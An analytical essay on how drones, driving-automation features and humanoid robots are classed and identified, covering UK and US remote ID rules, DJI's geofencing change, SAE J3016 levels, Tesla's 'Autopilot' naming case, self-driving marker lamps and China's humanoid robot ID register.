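Britain adopted the EU's seven drone classes, but many of its other rules apply from a lower weight than the EU's. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) says the EU law Britain inherited needed updating before manufacturers could comply with it. Since 1 January 2026, drones for the open category have been subject to British product standards, with classes from UK0 to UK6. The standards cover geo-awareness, remote identification and flashing lights.

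Drones in classes UK1, UK2, UK3, UK5 and UK6 have had to broadcast since the same date, as Security on Screen's *Understanding the UK's new 2026 Drone Class Mark System* explains. The CAA's *Remote ID in the UK* (2025) sets out a second stage, which from January 2028 adds UK0 drones, home-built drones and older unlabelled drones if they weigh at least 100 grams and have a camera. Model aircraft will also have to broadcast unless they have an exemption.

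A 249-gram camera drone bought in 2023 can fly in France without broadcasting its identity, but from 2028 its owner will have to make it broadcast in Britain. Some owners will presumably need an add-on, which is a nuisance, but the alternative is to wait for the old drones to wear out. It is also sensible to base the requirement on whether a drone has a camera, because a camera is a much better sign of a threat to privacy than a weight of 250 grams.

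Other duties also start at 100 grams. Pilots need a Flyer ID to fly any drone of at least that weight, and they get one by passing an online theory test, according to the drone dealer heliguy's *UK drone rules change January 1, 2026*. The person responsible for a drone needs an Operator ID if it weighs at least 100 grams and has a camera, or at least 250 grams and has none, according to the technology magazine T3. Makers could respond by building 99-gram camera drones, but that would leave little weight for a battery.

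Britain now allows drones of up to 900 grams to fly in the "Over People" subcategory if they are marked UK0, UK1, C0 or C1, according to FPV UK's *UK CAA Drone Rule Changes Explained*. The CAA will treat EU labels as equivalent to British ones until the end of 2027. After that, a C1 drone could lose its recognised class in Britain even though the drone itself has not changed.

### How many American drones broadcast

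The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires remote identification but does not sort drones into classes as Europe does. The rule covers nearly all drones above 0.55 pounds, according to FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. A pilot can buy a drone with the broadcast built in, add a broadcast module to an older one, or fly without either in an FAA-recognised area. The rule took effect in September 2023, but pilots who could not comply had until March 2024 under an FAA extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*.

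Researchers working with the FAA have since used the broadcasts to study how people fly. McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, reports that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting during the study. These shares are probably rough, because some registered drones may not be in use. Sensors also cannot pick up a drone that isn't broadcasting, so researchers have to compare the sensor data with other records.

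The signals also have a short range. McNabb reports that sensors picked them up reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten miles. That range is enough for a police officer looking for the pilot of a drone over a stadium, but an air-traffic controller would need a large network of sensors.

Broadcasting a drone's identity does not keep it below the usual ceiling of 400 feet (about 120 metres). Embry-Riddle, the university that led the study, says that of 6,037 flights by broadcasting drones with altitude data, at least 573 reached between 400 and 500 feet and at least 781 went higher. Together that is 22% of the flights, although some of the pilots may have had permission.

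The law firm Rupprecht Law found a similar problem in registration records for four drone makers. About 4,600 aircraft, or 62% of those makers' drones in one FAA register, appeared not to comply. Only 18 of them had a broadcast module listed. The firm chose these makers because it dealt with them often, so the figure does not represent American drones in general.

Police also have to know that the signal exists and be able to look it up, or it is not much of a deterrent. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), called remote identification a "digital license plate" but found that the FAA had few resources to help state and local police use it. Groups representing the police said the FAA had not told them how to use it.

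The messages may not be trustworthy. American rules do not require proof that a broadcast is authentic, according to *TBRD* (2025), which proposes a way to add it. A common industry standard allows for such proof. The EU regulation requires makers to reduce the scope for tampering but does not specify how. Karnow would have put an authenticating tag on every message, which would help investigators who rely on these signals.

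Market surveillance has produced less evidence about Europe's class labels. The nearest comparison is a 2025 joint check of radio-controlled toys, in which 71 of 88 products failed, mostly because of their radio emissions, according to the toy fair organiser Spielwarenmesse. Authorities had bought two-thirds of them online. Toys are not a good sample of drones, and the check did not concern drone classes, but cheap drones from similar online sellers probably do not do much better. Officials could start with the faults that are easy to find. Under the EU regulation, they can demand a correction if the label is missing or the serial number is in the wrong format, and they can check for a broadcast with a phone.

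### DJI's change from blocking to warning

For years DJI's drones had a geofencing system, GEO, that the law did not require. It stopped pilots from flying in places such as airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its apps in the United States would show the FAA's official map data instead of its own. "Restricted Zones", which blocked flights, became "Enhanced Warning Zones", which show an alert that the pilot can dismiss.

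DJI had already made the same change in Britain and parts of Europe. According to the camera website Newsshooter, the company began in January 2024 with countries that had published suitable maps, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025.

The company argued that the operator is legally responsible for each flight and should control it. Its policy chief, Adam Welsh, added that remote identification gives authorities the tools to enforce the existing rules, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports. The argument has some merit, because a block cannot easily distinguish a trespasser from a firefighter with permission, and it is strange for a company to decide where people may fly using its own map when an official one exists.

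But Welsh's argument depends on enforcement, and the American figures suggest that enforcement is weak. Police can trace a drone only if it broadcasts, somebody nearby receives the signal and an officer knows what to do with it. Even then, they usually find the pilot after the drone has entered the restricted area, whereas a block keeps most careless pilots out.

The timing made the decision look worse. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) notes that it came during the Los Angeles wildfires, when drones were interfering with firefighting, and while the US government was considering a ban on DJI. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cites a collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting plane as a reason to doubt that pilots could be trusted. However, the collision happened on 9 January, four days before the change,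 so the old system had not prevented it.

DJI's size is a better argument against its removal of geofencing. In *Study Highlights Drone Remote ID Limitations*, Aviation Week's Warwick calls the removal a safety concern because DJI dominates the American market. DroneXL puts the company's estimated share of sales at 76 to 90%. With a share that large, DJI's choice of settings affects almost as many flights as a law would. American regulators stopped authorising new foreign-made drone models in December 2025, but this does not remove the DJI drones people already own.

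DJI removed the blocks from some European countries a year before others, so researchers could test how much the blocks helped by comparing reports of drones near airports in Germany during 2024 with reports from countries that still had them. The comparison would have to allow for differences in drone sales and in how pilots report incidents, but it would be better evidence than a single collision.

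DJI could drop the blocks in Europe because the EU requires only a warning. It could not remove the warning from a C1 drone, because an update must leave the drone compliant with its class. The United States has no class requirement for the blocks or the warning, so DJI could remove the warning there in its next update.

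## Driving automation levels and lamps that mark a car as self-driving

The best-known classes for cars are the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an association of engineers, defines in a document known as J3016. A feature's level depends on what the manufacturer intends the human to do, so no test can establish it, whereas an inspector can class a drone by weighing it and timing its flight. Tesla has sold driver assistance under names that suggest a much higher level. Regulators disagree about whether a car should carry turquoise lamps to show people outside when it is driving itself.

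### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the edition of J3016 that SAE wrote jointly with the standards body ISO. It divides the work of driving between the human and the system:

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system can't continue | Where it works |
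|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | human | human | human | not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | human does one, system the other | human | human | limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial | system | human | human | limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | system | system | human, when the car asks | limited conditions |
| 4 | High | system | system | system | limited conditions |
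| 5 | Full | system | system | system | wherever a typical driver could drive |

At level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must respond when the car signals for help or has an obvious failure, such as a broken suspension. At level 4, the car must reach safety by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights.

The limited conditions, which may include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day, greatly affect how hard the driving is. Airport shuttles on their own enclosed track have been at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that copes with rain and mixed traffic on open roads needs much better technology. J3016 therefore warns against reading level 4 as "better" than level 2. It also imposes no requirements, so the levels become a class scheme only when a law attaches duties to them.

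An automation level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car. One car could have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking, so a level printed on the bodywork would be wrong for part of nearly every trip.

### Two cars that drive alike

Suppose two cars travel the same 20 kilometres of motorway. One is a family car whose manual requires the driver to watch the road at all times. The other is a prototype taxi that its maker eventually wants to run without supervision, but for now a test driver sits at the wheel. Both cars keep to their lanes and slow for the same lorry, and both drivers brake once when a van cuts in.

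The family car's feature is level 2 and the prototype's is level 4. Under J3016, the level depends on what the maker is designing the finished feature to do, so it is a mistake to class the prototype at level 2 just because a test driver supervises it. The levels stay the same even if the prototype's driver has to step in five times the next day and the family car's driver never does.

The human's behaviour doesn't change a car's automation level. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still supposed to take over, and someone who watches a film in a level 2 car is still the driver.

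A false automation level is much harder to expose than a false laser label, which a power meter can disprove. SAE concedes that nobody can specify a complete set of tests to verify a feature's level. An inspector can at least check whether the manual requires the driver to supervise the feature, which would put it at level 2 or below. This check exposes a maker that claims a higher level than its own manual supports, but not one whose car drives too poorly to be left unsupervised.

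### Does the ladder mislead buyers?

Critics object that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 leads people to expect the industry to advance one level at a time, and buyers to expect level 3 to be a better version of level 2. Defenders usually reply that the levels were written for engineers. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the document's tenth anniversary, describes J3016 as common terminology for technical work that later expanded to recognise the human roles. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the latest edition, the interviewee compares J3016 to a constitution under which other SAE groups write the detailed definitions.

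Engineers needed a shared vocabulary. Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means* is an interview with Barbara Wendling of Mercedes-Benz, who chaired the group that wrote the definitions. It points out that confusion about "autonomous driving" can slow the industry's own work as well as puzzle customers.

But the reply is only half convincing, because J3016 lists law, media and public discourse among the fields it is meant to serve. SAE International has also given the public reason to see the levels as a ladder. An early SAE leaflet advertised "a step-wise progression through the levels", and the 2021 edition of J3016 repeats nearly the same phrase a few pages after denying that the numbers imply a hierarchy.

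Most buyers need to know only whether they have to watch the road. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to J3016, puts it well: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". This reduces the scale to a single division between levels 2 and 3, which is less precise but much harder to misunderstand.

Carmakers have been blurring the line between levels 2 and 3. J3016 forbids fractional levels such as 2.5 because they obscure who is responsible for what, yet *China verbietet Mercedes-Idee*, in the German magazine auto motor und sport, describes a Mercedes sold in China as "Level 2++". The magazine also reports that Mercedes sold very few cars with its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, and that BMW dropped its own level 3 option in April 2026. This looks a little like bunching just below level 3, since a maker can keep improving a level 2 system while the driver stays responsible,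 whereas at level 3 the system has to watch the road. But weak demand for an expensive option may explain it just as well.

### Laws that use the levels and a law that avoids them

American regulators rely on J3016. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2026), cites it alongside a Texas statute in a footnote to a proposed rule on vehicles with automated driving systems. According to SAE International, some state laws define "autonomous" to roughly match level 3 and above. Legislators who borrow the levels don't have to draft their own definitions, but a vehicle's class under their laws then depends on its maker's intentions.

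Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a two-part test for self-driving instead of the levels. The maker must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government authorises vehicles that pass the test to drive themselves in particular places and circumstances.

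The family car from the example fails the Act's test because its driver has to monitor it. The prototype is intended to drive itself, but it also fails for as long as it needs a test driver to keep it safe. The Act therefore considers a car's design, as SAE does, but also its performance. Performance is harder to assess than a drone's weight. The safety principles that guide the decision must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so somebody has to estimate how safe such drivers are and collect enough evidence about the car to compare the two.

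Authorisation also makes a company answerable for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for its driving while the feature is on. A driver who wrongly believes that a car is authorised could crash and be prosecuted, so the Act also restricts marketing. Ministers can reserve particular words or symbols for authorised vehicles, and a separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. Both provisions are useful. Companies can check a list of reserved terms before they print anything, and the offence can still apply if a company invents a new word to avoid the list.

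### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California had to deal with product names after the cars were on the road. Tesla began using "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. Both features require an alert human driver, which puts them at level 2 at most. J3016 discourages the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars whose occupant isn't driving, and cars in which a system does any part of the driving.

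The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. Besides the feature names, it cited Tesla's marketing, which from May 2021 had described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV argued that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still could not.

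The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla said the department had known about both names for years and had allowed them. Tesla also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech. The complaint about delay is a fair criticism of the department, but the delay doesn't affect whether the names are misleading.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the department's decision on 16 December. The department accepted the finding that both names were misleading and broke state law, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before suspending the dealer licence.

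Tesla avoided a suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed the other product at issue "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The department accepted this name, although "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving", because a person who has to supervise the car is driving it.

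*Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla asked a Los Angeles court in February to vacate the order. According to ArcaMax, Tesla called the ruling "factually wrong" and wants to use both names again. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian owners bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims. The decision concerns whether owners may sue as a group, not whether the names misled them.

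Tesla's system stayed at a low automation level, which made the driver responsible, but its name suggested a high one. A regulator who checked only the formal level would have found nothing wrong. Dishonest laser sellers, by contrast, print a class that is too low.

### Turquoise lamps

A second SAE document, J3134, recommends marker lamps that show people outside a car when its automated driving system is on. Mercedes-Benz fitted turquoise ones to test cars and says they also let police see whether a driver is allowed to do something other than drive.

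AutoGuide's *Mercedes Gets Green Light on Turquoise Lights for Automated Driving* describes Drive Pilot as a level 3 system that drives at up to 40 miles per hour and requires the driver to be available to take over. Suppose a woman using it is reading a magazine in a traffic jam. A police officer in the next lane sees the turquoise lamps, which show that the car is driving itself, and leaves her alone. When the jam clears, the car asks her to drive, and the lamps go out once she takes over. If she is still reading a minute later, the officer can see that the lamps are off and stop her.

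In December 2023 Mercedes announced permits for turquoise lights from two American states. According to Roberts (2023), *Turquoise lights = AV for Mercedes in US*, California's permit covered test vehicles and was limited at first to two years, while Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year until the state changed its law. Germany followed in March 2025 with a permit that runs until July 2028. Interia's *Jest zgoda na nowe obowiązkowe światła. Dojdzie kolor turkusowy* notes that the regional authority in Stuttgart issued it for tests only. Mercedes has since given up the idea in favour of a Level 2++ system, according to UA.News' *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for autonomous vehicles*. The permits are therefore unlikely to produce much evidence about how other road users react.

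There is still no common international rule on turquoise lamps. AutoVision News reports that Mercedes, when announcing the American permits, acknowledged that the United States, China and the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations all lacked a general framework for the lamps on production cars. The company has also pointed to UN drafts that include the colour, but these don't authorise anyone to fit the lamps.

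China's lighting standard GB 4785, in force since July 2020, allows only white, yellow, orange and red lamps on ordinary vehicles. Li Auto nevertheless fitted a blue-green lamp to its L9 in 2022, and Xpeng, Nio, BYD and Xiaomi followed, each with its own criteria for switching the lamp on. auto motor und sport reports that the industry ministry told companies to stop, and that an explicit ban has applied to newly registered cars since 27 July 2026. The government had a decent reason to step in, because a lamp whose meaning varies by brand is worse than no lamp, but it could also have written a single rule for when the lamp may be lit.

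On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed a rule allowing cyan lamps that mark a car as self-driving in the United States. A car could show four to eight steady lamps when nobody inside is expected to watch the road, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). The lamps would have to be at least 15 inches above the ground, visible from every side and no brighter than parking lights, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. They would switch off automatically once a human had to watch the road again, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Otomobillere yeni aydınlatma rengi*.

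Turquoise lamps mark the line between levels 2 and 3, where buyers also need a clear line. But as Rzeczpospolita's *Komputer za kierownicą?* points out, the lamps don't show whether the driver's seat is empty. A level 3 car would show the same lamps as a taxi with nobody in it, so a police officer at a crash would still have to look inside.

The bigger weakness is that the lamps would be optional. Potter notes in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless car without them would remain legal. If 40 of the 100 self-driving cars in a town had lamps, a pedestrian could rely on a lit lamp to mean that a car was driving itself, but could not conclude from the lack of one that a human was driving.

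### What people want and how they behave

The Driverless Futures project, led by researchers at University College London, surveyed 4,860 members of the British public in late 2021. Space Daily's *UK public want self-driving cars to be labelled* (2022) reports that 86% wanted self-driving vehicles to carry labels distinguishing them from human-driven ones. The researchers had interviewed 50 experts involved in developing the technology before writing the survey questions. They found that the experts tended to play down concerns that the public took seriously.

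Stilgoe's *Driverless Futures*, the project's dataset, describes two further survey rounds, one with 1,890 Americans in early 2022 and a shortened one with 80 experts. The experts were a convenience sample, chosen because the researchers could easily reach them, so their answers are a much weaker guide to expert opinion than the main survey is to public opinion. Few of the British respondents can have encountered a self-driving car in 2021, and they gave up nothing by supporting a label. The 86% figure is good evidence that people want to be told when a car is self-driving, but it does not show that telling them would make them safer.

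Other studies have suggested that road users would prefer extra lamps, according to Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself* (2024). Alexander Mankowsky, a former futurist at Mercedes, argues that nobody outside a slow car can tell whether it has a cautious driver, a distracted one or a computer avoiding every risk. He says a simple coloured light at the front and back would let people adjust.

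Other drivers might take advantage of a car they can tell is self-driving. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that NHTSA had received about 30 comments on its proposal by 2 November. In one comment, Maxim Vovenko warns that drivers who expect an automated car to avoid every collision may cut in front of it or brake sharply to make it yield. Volvo had the same worry in 2016, when it planned to leave the self-driving cars in a London trial unmarked.

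The best-known field experiment did not find this, though it is plausible. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford disguised a driver as a car seat and had the car pass 67 pedestrians and cyclists. People noticed that the car seemed to have no driver but mostly dealt with it smoothly. They had trouble when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

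That result doesn't answer Vovenko's argument, because each person encountered a strange car only once, on or near a campus, and had no chance to learn that it always gives way. A commuter who merges in front of the same taxis every morning would learn this within weeks. The experiment also didn't compare lamps. It only tested a car whose driver's seat looked empty.

A better test would send the same car along the same route for several months and switch its lamps on for randomly chosen trips. Researchers could then measure how small a gap other drivers accept when they pull out in front of it. If drivers accept a gap of three seconds when the lamps are on but leave four when they are off, the lamps lead drivers to take more risk. The car's driving style would have to stay the same, because a cautious style may reveal that it is self-driving even without lamps. China could provide a rougher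 comparison if older cars keep their lamps while new ones of the same model are sold without them.

### The right to know against the risk of bullying

Pedestrians and cyclists have not agreed to share the road with self-driving cars, which is a good reason to tell them when a car is driving itself. Knowing this also helps a pedestrian who would otherwise wait for a nod from the person behind the wheel, since in a level 3 car that person may be reading.

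Leaving out the lamp gives self-driving cars only limited protection from bullying by other drivers. Many robotaxis have conspicuous sensors, and local drivers soon recognise them even without a lamp. Leaving it out does more to disguise a private car that looks like any other. With that kind of car, though, police officers most need to know whether the driver may look away, and a car with cameras on every side can record anyone who deliberately brakes in front of it.

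On present evidence, the case for a lamp is stronger than the case against, at least for private cars at level 3 and above. The lamp would have to be compulsory for those cars, so that people could assume a human was driving when it was off. People would also have to learn what the lamp means, as Mercedes itself says in its comments to the American regulator, according to SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*. If a trial showed that drivers regularly cut in front of lit cars, regulators could replace the lamp with a short-range radio broadcast like the one drones use. Police could still identify self-driving cars, but pedestrians would lose most of the benefit.

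## China's identity codes for humanoid robots

In May 2026 a committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened a register that gives each humanoid robot a 29-character code for life, much as the European Parliament had proposed in 2017. The code links to a record of the robot's intelligence level, its repairs and the current condition of its joints and battery. More than 28,000 robots had codes by early June. Chinese officials said every humanoid "must" have one, but companies were joining voluntarily, and the ministry did not propose a compulsory version until December.

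### The code and the record behind it

MIIT set up its standards committee for humanoid robots in December 2025, according to Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026). MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists a ministry official, Xie Shaofeng, as chairman. The deputy chairmen include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, the two largest makers of humanoids. These companies are therefore helping to write rules they are supposed to follow, which should make the rules practical but may give smaller makers less say.

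The register came with a standard for managing humanoids from production to recycling. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) explains how the standard divides the code:

| Characters | What they identify | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | country of origin | CN |
| 3–6 | manufacturer | 0A17 |
| 7–12 | model | HR2B05 |
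| 13–29 | individual robot | 00000000000004821 |

The linked record contains everything else. In May 2026 the Chinese news site ECNS reported that this includes the robot's hardware, intelligence level, maintenance history and uses, as well as live data on joint wear, battery status and how accurately the robot is working.

Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) adds that the model number shows the robot's capability level. Keeping the level only in the record would be safer. The code can never change, according to People's Daily Online's *人型ロボットに「統一ID」が導入* (2026), so a level written into it would be wrong after the first big upgrade.

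Guangming Daily also says that someone who meets a robot in the street could scan its code with a phone to see its maker, model and production date, but the newspaper does not mention the owner. In March 2026 a humanoid in Macau reportedly startled passers-by, and police took it away. In a case like that, the operator's registration number, which European drones broadcast, is more useful than the maker's name.

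It is also unclear which robots count as humanoids. *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* (Jiang) describes the register as covering bipedal robots. But *2024年人形机器人十大创新产品揭晓* (Wang, 2025), a list of the ten most innovative humanoids of 2024 compiled for a Chinese electronics newspaper, includes models on wheels. A wheeled robot with two arms can injure someone by dropping a box as easily as one with legs can.

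### Five levels of intelligence

The Chinese Institute of Electronics, which also helped to organise the drafting of the lifecycle standard, had published a standard for grading humanoids a year earlier. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) describes five levels, from L1 to L5, and four abilities:

- perception and cognition, which means understanding the surroundings and the robot's own state
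- decision-making and learning, which includes planning tasks
- execution, which covers balance, navigation and control of the joints and hands
- collaboration with people and other machines

The standard has 22 primary indicators for these abilities. According to China Daily, companies can use it to design products, compare them and declare what they can do. This sounds like self-classification. Companies that classify their own products usually gain by claiming a low class, as laser makers do, but a robot maker gains by claiming a high level because customers pay for intelligence and no reported duty depends on the level.

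China already has a stricter arrangement for phones and other consumer devices. In July 2026 it awarded Level 3 certificates to 66 devices from 17 companies under a national standard for AI devices, as Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026) reports. The standard covers six kinds of product, including televisions and smart glasses but not humanoids, according to the technology site Leikeji. Outside testing of humanoids is possible too. CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, has tested one made by the company Leju, as it announced in *The first batch of humanoid robots!*

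Unitree's G1, which is sold online, shows how difficult it would be to assign a level. It has 23 to 43 joints, depending on the version, and can stand up dynamically and twirl a stick, according to Wang. Here is how the four abilities might look with two kinds of software:

| Ability | G1 under remote control | G1 that plans its own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and cognition | low, because the operator interprets the camera picture | higher |
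| Decision-making and learning | low, because the operator decides | higher |
| Execution | strong in movement, but delicate grasping needs an optional hand | much the same |
| Collaboration | mostly the operator's | depends on the software |

Suppose an assessor gives the remote-controlled G1 a 4 for execution and a 2 for each of the other three abilities. Its overall level could be 2 based on its weakest ability, 2.5 based on the average, or 4 based on its strongest. China Daily does not explain how to combine the four results, and a maker that can choose the method will probably not rate its robot by its weakest ability.

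A robotics centre in Shanghai and several companies had already released competing guidelines for grading humanoids and embodied intelligence, according to Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025). An "L3" in the record therefore means little unless the record also names the scale and the tester. Companies and universities have started drafting seven national standards for testing perception, planning, motion control and other capabilities, as Zhitong Finance's *Preparation of national standards for a series of test methods* reports. These standards would be a better basis for the levels than a maker's declaration.

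### One robot from the factory to the scrapyard

Under the rules described in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (Zhou, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the manufacturer gives each humanoid robot its identity code and monitors quality throughout production. Some factories already track individual parts. At one in Beijing, each of a robot's more than 1,000 parts has its own ID, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

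The standard also requires every humanoid robot sold or used in China to have an entry in the product information system. This would include imported robots.

Two years later, a motor in the robot's knee fails. If the motor counts as a key part, the repair company needs authorisation from whoever manages the robot's record. The company then has to link the code to the repaired robot again and retest the robot. This is sensible, since a knee motor that is slightly too strong or badly calibrated could make the robot fall on a customer.

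When the shopping centre scraps the robot, somebody has to erase all its stored data and remove every link to its code before recycling. Otherwise, a scrap dealer could end up with two years of video of the shoppers.

If a repair shop builds one working robot from the top half of one robot and the legs of another, the new robot could have either code. Car registers avoid this problem by identifying each car by its chassis, and a robot register will need to choose a part that serves the same purpose.

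### A new level without a new part

The retest after a repair is the most useful part of the scheme for keeping a robot's class up to date. Karnow's tags could identify a program but not show that it had changed, and the European Parliament's register had the same weakness. But as Zhou describes it, replacing a key part triggers the retest, and a robot's intelligence depends mostly on its software, so a software update could change its intelligence without triggering one.

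The Foundation for American Innovation treats autonomy as a property of a robot's control software and divides it into three levels. A non-autonomous robot follows a fixed script or a remote operator. A low-autonomy robot adjusts its movements to what it senses, but people have specified every possible sequence of actions beforehand. A high-autonomy robot can be told to load the dishwasher and will work out which items to pick up and where to put them.

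A software update could move the guide robot in Wuhan from the second level to the third overnight without changing its knees or its identity code. The robot might then decide to carry a customer's pushchair down a staircase, a task nobody had tested. The shopping centre would have had to retest the robot after fitting a new knee motor, but not after this update.

One remedy is to record a level for each combination of robot and software version, and to require a new test when an update lets the robot plan actions it could not before. Testing every update would be slow. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, suggests borrowing a US Food and Drug Administration approach to medical software, in which a maker gets advance approval for certain categories of change. A maker could then improve a robot's speech recognition without a new test, but would need one to improve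 its ability to lift people. This seems the best compromise so far, although somebody would still have to check that an update belonged to an approved category.

### How many robots have a code

By 9 June 2026, according to Zhou, the register covered more than 100 companies, 200 models and 28,000 robots. Unitree had connected all its machines. More than 30 leading companies had signed agreements to promote the scheme, as had a group of cities including Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo.

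ECNS puts the number of Chinese humanoid makers at more than 140, so most of them had joined. The share of robots with codes is harder to estimate because shipment figures for 2026 conflict. ECNS also reports that China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives more than 40,000. But Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* cites a market research firm that credits AgiBot with 8,400 robots and 44% of the world market, which implies only about 19,000 worldwide in that half-year, nearly all of them Chinese. China had therefore shipped between about 33,000 and 54,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, and the 28,000 codes would cover between half and 85% of them. The comparison is rough because some of the coded robots may be older and others may not have left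 the factory.

There appears to be no later public count, and the June figure is quickly going out of date. PrimeBOT, which makes consumer robots, built 5,000 in two weeks that autumn, and China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. A large factory can easily add a code to each robot it makes, so the number of repairs that have led to a retest would be more informative, because retesting takes effort after the sale.

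### Is the code compulsory?

Guangming Daily acknowledged in June that only group standards existed so far. In China, associations and similar bodies publish group standards, and companies can choose whether to adopt them. The "must" in the press reports therefore applies only to companies that want to comply with the standard. Zhou's report mentions no fine or sales ban for a company that ignores it. The committee could not have imposed either, because its job under MIIT's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, is to propose, draft and promote standards.

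A voluntary standard can still be hard to avoid. If a city bought only coded robots for its hospitals, a maker that wanted those contracts would have to join the scheme. Karnow expected similar pressure from airlines and hotels that would turn away uncertified agents. The agreements with the cities make this plausible, but an agreement to promote the scheme doesn't require a city to buy only coded robots.

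The status of the existing codes is uncertain. Shortly before the launch, the innovation centre running the project in Hubei province had finished coding tests for its first group of companies. ECNS reported that official numbering would begin only after the relevant national standards came out. Within weeks, the platform announced its 28,000 codes without those standards in place.

The national standards have moved slowly since. In August 2026 the ministry published a draft guide to future humanoid standards, which includes rules for unique identifiers and a method for grading abilities, according to Zhou's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意* (2026). On 2 December the ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards and gave the public a week to comment, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (MIIT, 2026). One of them, on ethical design, would require each robot to have a unique, tamper-proof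 code, according to Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

Drafting the ethics standard should take 18 months, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). A compulsory code is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. If the national rules use a different format, robots that already have a permanent code will need a new one.

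The same standard would require humanoids to keep reminding users that they are robots, to have a single button that turns off any emotional mode, and to ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact. As reported, these requirements would apply to robots of every intelligence level. A uniform rule is reasonable for the reminder, since even a simple robot can mislead a confused patient. It would make less sense for physical safety tests, which should be tougher for a robot that chooses its own actions.

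### Better evidence or more surveillance?

Xie, the committee's chairman, justifies the register mainly by arguing that, without a trustworthy chain of data, it is hard to tell whether a user's mistake or a defect caused an accident. Suppose the robot in Wuhan falls on a child. If the record shows that a repair company replaced the knee motor a week earlier and skipped the retest, the family's lawyer has a good case against that company. If the knee was fine but the robot misjudged where the child was standing, data on joint wear will not help much, and the lawyer would need to know what the robot sensed and which software it was running.

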